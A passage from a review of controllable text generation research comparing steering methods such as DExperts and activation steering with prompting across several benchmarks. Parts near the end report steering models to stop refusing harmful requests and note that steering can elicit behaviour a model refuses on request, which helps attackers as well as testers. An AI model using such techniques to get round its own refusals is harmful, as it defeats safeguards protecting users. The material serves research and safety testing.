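The 2022 re-run is also evidence that DExperts can work when people other than its developers run it. Gu and colleagues got clear control from it on two prompts that almost always lead to negative text. The 50.5% is therefore not evidence about DExperts. The same fault affects Lorandi and Belz's other figures for it, including the perplexity of 64.9 and the best score for single-word variety among the sentiment systems. These figures probably describe ordinary GPT-2 text. Without the DExperts pair, the correlation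 between original and re-run scores rises from 0.31 to 0.74, just short of statistical significance for seven pairs.

### The CAT-PAW results

CAT-PAW, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, is added to other guided-decoding methods. It weakens or strengthens the steering at each token, depending on whether the base model was already likely to use words related to the attribute. The "original" sentiment score of 52.1% is for CAT-PAW on top of GeDi. It covers only positive requests on the two negative prompts, and it averages over a range of steering strengths, including weak ones. The same combination scored 60.5% at its best strength. The settings that Lorandi and Belz list for CAT-PAW are mostly PPLM's, so they apparently ran a different combination on easier prompts, which makes an increase of 13 points unsurprising.

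The topic score of 49.09% looks like a copying error. Gu and colleagues measured topic control by counting topic keywords, not with a classifier, so this score would mean that about half of all words were keywords. The same figure appears in their sentiment results, as the average for CAT-PAW on top of PPLM.

In the five remaining pairs, four scores fell by 2 to 15 points and one rose by 3. This is still some evidence that original papers present their methods favourably, but it is a much milder finding than a correlation of 0.31 suggests.

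### An earlier reproduction with the same code

Prior CTG's drop of 8 points is harder to explain, because the same researchers had previously obtained the higher scores. In *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) re-ran Multi CTG and three versions of Prior CTG from the released code and models. For each requested combination, they generated five texts from each of the 35 PPLM prompts.

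| System and attribute | Original | 2024 reproduction | 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment alone | 99.7% | 99.3% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic alone | 97.8% | 98.2% | 89.7% |
| Multi CTG, sentiment with other attributes | 86.7% | 84.9% | 50.1% |
| Multi CTG, topic with other attributes | 84.8% | 84.5% | 24.9% |

A stricter scoring rule may account for some of the fall in topic control. The original script apparently checked only whether the classifier for the requested topic passed a threshold, so a text could count as both business and world news. In 2026, the requested topic had to score higher than the other three. Averaging the three sentiment classifiers is unlikely to explain Prior CTG's sentiment result, because all three gave it almost the same score. A change in how the system generated the text seems more likely.

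Multi CTG's 2026 scores are at chance for both attributes. They cover more prompt sets than the 2024 scores, but harder prompts would be unlikely to eliminate control entirely. The 2024 result makes a fault in the 2026 run more likely.

In their reproduction, Lorandi and Belz also found problems in the original papers. The text names Perspective API as the toxicity classifier, but the published script uses a DeBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw data. They tried both, and the DeBERTa scores were closer to the published ones. The non-toxicity figures for Multi CTG, including those for negative but civil text, may therefore come from DeBERTa rather than Perspective API. The papers also don't make clear what some averages and standard deviations cover, and the code for perplexity and variety was missing.

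Even so, all 31 pairwise rankings stayed the same. Non-toxicity changed most, rising from 90.7% to 96.9% for the basic version of Prior CTG, but it rose for every system, and an error that affects all systems alike can leave their ranking unchanged. However, the reproduction left out the competing methods, so it did not test whether Gu and colleagues' systems beat them.

The 2026 comparison also lacks a toxicity test, human judges and an unsteered model, and both prompted models date from 2023. An unsteered model would have scored about 50% for sentiment, close to DExperts' 50.4%, which would have made the fault easy to see. Reproducing one published score under its original conditions before changing anything would be another easy check.

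### Comparing gains on different attributes

Matching conditions make two methods comparable on one attribute, but they do not show whether a gain in sentiment control is larger than a gain in detoxification. Suppose a method raises the positive rate from 50% to 60% and lowers expected maximum toxicity from 0.5 to 0.4. There is no natural way to convert one change into the other, even though both look like ten points out of a hundred. The positive rate is the share of texts that are positive, while expected maximum toxicity is the average of a classifier's scores for the most toxic text from each prompt.

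How well DExperts seems to control sentiment compared with toxicity depends on the toxicity score. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it raised the positive rate on neutral prompts by 44 points. It lowered the toxic rate by 39 points but expected maximum toxicity by only 0.21. DExperts therefore seems to control sentiment slightly better than toxicity by the first toxicity score, and twice as well by the second. Sampling 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25 would change both toxicity scores but not the expected positive rate.

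An average of the two scores implicitly gives one point of positive rate the same weight as 0.01 of toxicity. The operator of a children's website would presumably give toxicity far more weight, but a company that generates product descriptions might not.

Comparing ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of different units, but a method's rank can differ between attributes even within one study. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the version of DExperts with only an anti-expert ranked second of five steering methods for toxic rate, ahead of GeDi and fine-tuning. It ranked fourth for positive sentiment on neutral prompts, behind both. The other four methods kept the same relative order on both attributes.

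Here is an invented example with four methods. The unsteered model has a positive rate of 50% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.30. The average score is the mean of the positive rate and 100 × (1 − toxicity). The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

normalised gain = (score − unsteered score) / (best possible score − unsteered score)

| Method | Positive rate | Expected maximum toxicity | Average score | Average rank | Average normalised gain |
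|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.24 | 85.5 | 2.5 | 55% |
| B | 70% | 0.06 | 82.0 | 2.5 | 60% |
| C | 78% | 0.18 | 80.0 | 2.0 | 48% |
| D | 74% | 0.21 | 76.5 | 3.0 | 39% |

A wins by average score, B by normalised gain and C by average rank. The average score favours A because the positive rate can improve by up to 50 points but toxicity by only 0.30, so sentiment dominates the average.

Ranking uses only the order of the scores, so A's lead of 17 points over C in sentiment counts for no more than C's lead of 4 points over D. The result also depends on which other methods are in the table. D is worse than C on both attributes, but including it makes C the winner. Without D, methods A, B and C would tie with an average rank of 2.

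Normalised gains assume that a perfect score is the right target and that closing half of the gap to it is equally valuable for every attribute. DExperts achieves 89% of the possible gain in positive rate on neutral prompts. For toxicity, it achieves 75% of the possible reduction in toxic rate but 40% of the possible reduction in expected maximum toxicity, so the result still depends on the choice of score. Normalised gains are also unstable when the unsteered model is already close to perfect. If that model produces safe text 96% of the time, a gain of two percentage points closes half the gap but may be noise.

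Separate trade-off curves for each attribute need fewer assumptions, because readers can apply their own weights. Comparing two methods' curves still assumes that the quality score means the same thing for both, and a curve that stops at a low steering strength may not show where a method breaks down. Gu and colleagues reduce each curve to its slope, the rise in perplexity per unit of control. For positive sentiment, DExperts had a slope of 64.5, so ten more points of positivity raised perplexity by about 6.5 points. With CAT-PAW, the slope fell to 29.8 in the better of two versions. Slopes for different attributes are no easier to compare than the original scores, because one is perplexity per unit of positivity and another is perplexity per unit of toxicity.

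## Steering methods against a prompting baseline

Current chat models follow instructions, so a user who wants a cheerful answer can ask for one. A steering method that needs training data or access to a model's activations is worth using only if it offers something that a prompt does not. Several benchmarks now compare steering methods with prompts on the same models, using the same judge, which removes many of the mismatches between separate studies.

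### What instructions achieve on their own

Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (2024), measured how well models do when they are only told what to write. Their benchmark, CoDI-Eval, has 9,060 instructions for six tasks: sentiment, topic, sentiment and topic together, length, keywords and avoiding toxicity. For most tasks they wrote 20 instructions by hand and had GPT-3.5 produce and reword many more, because a model may obey one phrasing of a request and miss another. Classifiers and simple rules score the answers. These are some of the success rates:

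| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Sentiment and topic | Avoiding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 93.5% | 70.2% | 93.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.0% | 95.1% | 76.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 85.9% | 91.4% | 68.6% | 56.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 84.8% | 92.4% | 64.8% | 20.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, base version | 63.5% | 70.1% | 38.7% | 5.9% |

Even the small chat models of 2023 produced the requested sentiment about 85% of the time, on a task with nine sentiment categories, including fear and disgust. Producing a requested sentiment and topic together was harder, and the four chat models' joint success rates were 8 to 15 percentage points below the product of their separate rates. Some of that gap may come from the classifiers, which agreed with human judgments on 89.5% of the combined answers, compared with 94.5% for sentiment and 98.5% for topic.

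The toxicity column makes the models look worse than they typically are. It covers 203 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a model passes a prompt only if all 20 of its continuations score 0.5 or lower on Perspective API. The pass rate can therefore be low even when most continuations are harmless. If 8% of Vicuna's continuations were toxic, spread evenly over the prompts, it would pass only about 19% of the prompts.

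Instructions fail most often when they require precision. GPT-3.5 met 98% of requests for at least a certain number of words, but only 6% of requests for an exact number. CoDI-Eval compares models rather than steering methods, so its scores provide a baseline for steering methods but don't show whether steering works better than prompting.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues compared steering methods with prompting in AxBench. For prompting, they put a model-written passage about the target concept before the user's question. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example in which the passage asks for references to programming constructs and data structures, and the question is how to make a cake. Target concepts are often unrelated to the question like this, so the task itself involves some loss of relevance.

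The other methods learned each concept from up to 144 example answers. LoReFT trains low-rank changes to the activations in several layers. ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept, and DiffMean uses the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. The last method in the table takes its direction from a sparse autoencoder. Each score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, averaged over the two layers tested in each model.

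| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting has a clear lead only on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, it ties with LoReFT, and prompting's score varies by 0.03 between the two lists of concepts. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues later class it as activation steering, so steering matched prompting on Gemma-2-2B only under Yang and colleagues' classification.

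In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenge the sparse autoencoder's poor result. They selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench. Wu and colleagues had already blamed part of the weakness on automatic feature labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. But LoRA scored well below prompting on the larger model, so matching LoRA would not close the gap to prompting.

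### Broad requests and exact ones

SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, varies how specific the request is. It covers language features, sentiment and personality, with eight concepts at each of three levels in each domain. One sentiment example runs as follows:

- Level 1 sets the general aim, which is to show high enthusiasm.
- Level 2 sets the manner, which is to use celebratory emphasis.
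- Level 3 sets the wording, which is to use "hooray".

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared prompting, with and without three examples, against three kinds of activation steering: DiffMean, PCA (the main direction of variation among activations) and RePS, which learns a direction from pairs of good and bad answers. GPT-4.1 mini graded concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic mean of these scores, averaged over the three models.

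| Method | All domains, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Sentiment, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| Prompt, no examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 | 3.15 | 3.17 | 2.79 |
| Prompt, three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.39 | 3.33 | 2.93 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.57 | 1.18 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
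| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 | 1.59 | 1.61 | 0.02 |

For broad aims, the better steering methods nearly match a prompt without examples. In a few cases they score higher than prompting. For personality at level 2 on Gemma-2-9B, RePS scored 3.48 and the better prompt scored 3.27. The paper describes control as weakening at finer levels, and the decline is abrupt. DiffMean does as well at level 2 as at level 1, then fails almost completely when the request is for an exact word.

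The likely reason is that DiffMean adds the same steering vector at every token. That suits a tone, which runs through the whole answer, but "hooray" has to appear at one suitable place. The training pairs also differ as little as possible, so at level 3 a single word barely changes an average over the answer.

The level 3 scores for DiffMean mostly come from answers with very little steering. The researchers chose each strength using five validation questions, and for about three quarters of the level 3 concepts they chose 1, the lowest value in their settings. On Gemma-2-9B, these answers were about as relevant and fluent as the unsteered model's but lacked the required word, so the search evidently found no strength that worked.

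This pattern may also explain part of prompting's lead in AxBench, where many concepts are close to single tokens. Results from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) are consistent with this. The paper introduced PSR, which trains activation steering to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a strength that varies by token. PSR compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personas, but prompting stayed ahead on IFEval, a test of precise instructions.

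### SteerScope

AxBench and SteerEval measure damage only to the steered answer itself. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, also measures what steering does to the rest of the model's abilities. It covers 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B: 19 kinds of activation steering, two prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The concepts come from the same source as AxBench's. There are 15 metrics:

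- one for the target, the concept grade from 0 to 2;
- eleven for side effects, namely relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, precise instructions, truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones;
- three for how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much of it survives with less training data, and how much it depends on which examples are used.

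The cheaper tests use all 500 concepts and the expensive ones 50. Full fine-tuning is the exception, with 20 concepts throughout.

The next table shows results for the smaller model on English questions, with each adjustable method set to the strength that gave its best overall score. Changes are in grade points relative to the unsteered model. The overall score is again the harmonic mean.

| Method | Concepts | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
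|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 50 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Fixed prompt | 50 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| LoRA | 50 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| LoReFT | 50 | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Full fine-tuning | 13 | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| DiffMean | 50 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

DiffMean is worse than the model-written prompt in every column. LoRA and LoReFT add more of the concept but lose more relevance. Full fine-tuning loses the most relevance, but its row covers only the 13 text concepts among its 20, so its rank is uncertain.

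DiffMean might have done better at another layer. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20 to match the published settings of three newer methods. In AxBench, DiffMean scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the same model and 0.18 at layer 20. A similar gain here would narrow its deficit but not eliminate it.

No activation steering method beat the model-written prompt on the full set of side effects. On both models and at every strength tested, any method that produced more of the target concept than the prompt also caused more side effects. This was true even though most steering methods were tested at 14 strengths and the prompt at only one setting. It was also true of A-PSR, the version of PSR that acts in all layers, despite its higher overall score.

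### How the composite works

To compare side effects on one scale, Yang and colleagues turn each of the eleven metrics into a loss and average them:

dⱼ = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of metric j

composite = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

The composite is the average loss across metrics as a percentage of each metric's range, so 0.12 means a 12% loss. The sign is reversed for metrics where lower is better, such as bias. At its chosen strength, A-PSR raised the concept grade by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

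Equal weights are only one possible choice, so the researchers recomputed every composite with a million random sets of weights. They counted how often the prompt was undominated, meaning no other method had both more of the concept and a lower composite.

| Kind of weights | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 100% | 100% |
| Any set equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

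The result is therefore robust unless a user cares about only a few of the side effects. For a user who needs only good arithmetic, that is the only relevant metric, and some steering methods beat the prompt on individual metrics.

An undominated method is not necessarily the best one. A method with very small side effects can be undominated even if it does little, because a rival has to beat it on both effect and side effects. The prompt does not dominate A-PSR either, because A-PSR produces more of the concept. The finding rules out improving on prompting without adding side effects, but it leaves open whether the extra effect justifies them.

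Changing the weights also cannot prevent gains on one metric from cancelling losses on another in the composite. Suppose steering raised a model's compliance with harmful requests by 10 percentage points and lowered its refusal of harmless ones by 10 points. Under equal weights, the composite would not change, although the model had become less safe.

The other feature, which may favour prompting, is that five of the eleven metrics come from tests that compare the model's scores for a few fixed answers. A prompt that asks for mentions of a bridge has little bearing on which answer scores highest, whereas activation steering alters the computation that produces the scores. The same prompt could disrupt a written answer more.

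### What steering can add

A steering strength can take any value, so an operator can raise it until the effect is sufficient. Prompts can be adjusted more crudely, by changing their wording. SteerScope's fixed prompt instructs the model to include the concept even where it makes no sense. On Gemma-2-9B, this prompt raised the concept grade by 1.45 points and lowered relevance by 0.51, while the model-written prompt raised the concept grade by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04.

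These two prompts also qualify the claim that steering reaches a higher peak. On the larger model, A-PSR gained 1.41 points, much more than the model-written prompt but slightly less than the blunt one. However, it lost only 0.20 points of relevance, less than the blunt prompt did. A-PSR may therefore be the better choice for a user who wants a very strong effect, if its other side effects are acceptable.

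That advantage depends on training data. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR's gain in overall score on the larger model was 0.91, compared with 1.06 for the model-written prompt, which needs no examples. When the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the prompt kept its full effect on the smaller model, while A-PSR kept 92% and DiffMean 46%. On the larger model, A-PSR and the prompt kept about the same share of their effect.

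Steering has a clearer purpose when a model ignores its prompt or another prompt overrides it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) gives jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's rules, as one reason to explore control through activations, but it found that steering is not a dependable substitute for prompting. The effect of the 36 directions it tested dropped significantly when the task changed to summarising or writing emails. Combining up to four directions weakened the traits and made the text less coherent.

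*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found the largest differences between steering and prompting in hallucination and role-play. Steering raised scores for hallucination, meaning invented facts, by over 60 points more than prompting did, but it did 40 to 60 points worse for roles such as a doctor or Marie Curie. A plausible explanation is that models have been trained to resist requests for false statements but readily play roles when asked. If so, steering is most useful for producing behaviour that a model would refuse to show on request, which helps both safety testers and attackers.

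Researchers also steer models to find out what causes a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computed a direction from answers that had gone off course and added it halfway through a large network to test whether it changed the outcome. Prompting could not test this, because it does not isolate a single internal direction.

A steering method can improve the average result while failing on many inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. On average, the vectors from all seven types shifted the model in the intended direction, but the size of the shift varied widely between inputs.

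### Unintended changes in safety

Steering can also alter safety behaviour that nobody meant to touch. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five activation steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and then measured everything else on 18 datasets. Their score for unintended change, which they call entanglement, is

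entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

where the average runs over the datasets outside the target. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. Changes of +0.2 and −0.2 give an entanglement of 0.2, whereas SteerScope's composite would count them as zero. The drawback is that an improvement counts as heavily as a loss.

Social behaviour, which includes flattery, favouring certain brands and trying to prolong a conversation, changed most, worsening by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26%. Reducing hallucinations moved political answers 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another, so a side effect measured on one model may not hold for another.

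Siu and colleagues used the toxicity benchmark ToxiGen to ask models whether they agreed with hateful statements. Removing refusals made Llama 3.1 8B do much worse on this test but left Qwen 2.5 7B almost unchanged, so removing refusals does not necessarily make a model more hateful.

Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2%. This effect seems milder than SteerScope's results, but Siu and colleagues' standard procedure discards any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. Steering only on prompts that resemble the target usually gave a better balance, but it failed for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions. All five methods steer activations, so the results do not show whether a prompt with the same aim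 would have caused fewer changes.

### Gaps in the benchmarks

These benchmarks provide little evidence on toxicity and sentiment, the two attributes the older literature measures most. AxBench and SteerScope use concepts taken from sparse autoencoder features, and most are neither toxicity nor sentiment. SteerEval includes sentiment but not toxicity. CoDI-Eval includes both attributes but tests no steering methods. AxBench, SteerEval and SteerScope also leave out guided decoding, so they do not show how DExperts or RAD would compare with a prompt on the same chat model. These three also do not test a prompt and a steering method together, an obvious option in practice.

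A language model gives the main grades in all three. Wu and colleagues checked their model's grades against those of five people, who each graded 30 answers. The model's grades correlated with the human ones at 0.58, and the people's grades correlated with each other at 0.57. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but the agreement was only moderate and the sample was small. This is adequate support for the gap between prompting and DiffMean, but much weaker support for the gap between prompting and LoReFT on the smaller model.

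The largest model in the three benchmarks has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Prompting should improve as models get better at following instructions, and its AxBench score rose by half from the 2-billion to the 9-billion model while DiffMean's did not change. But A-PSR's gain in SteerScope also rose with size, from 0.95 to 1.18, so two sizes of one model family are not enough to predict how the methods would rank on a much larger model. Outside users usually cannot access a closed model's activations, so they can only use prompting and whatever fine-tuning the developer offers.
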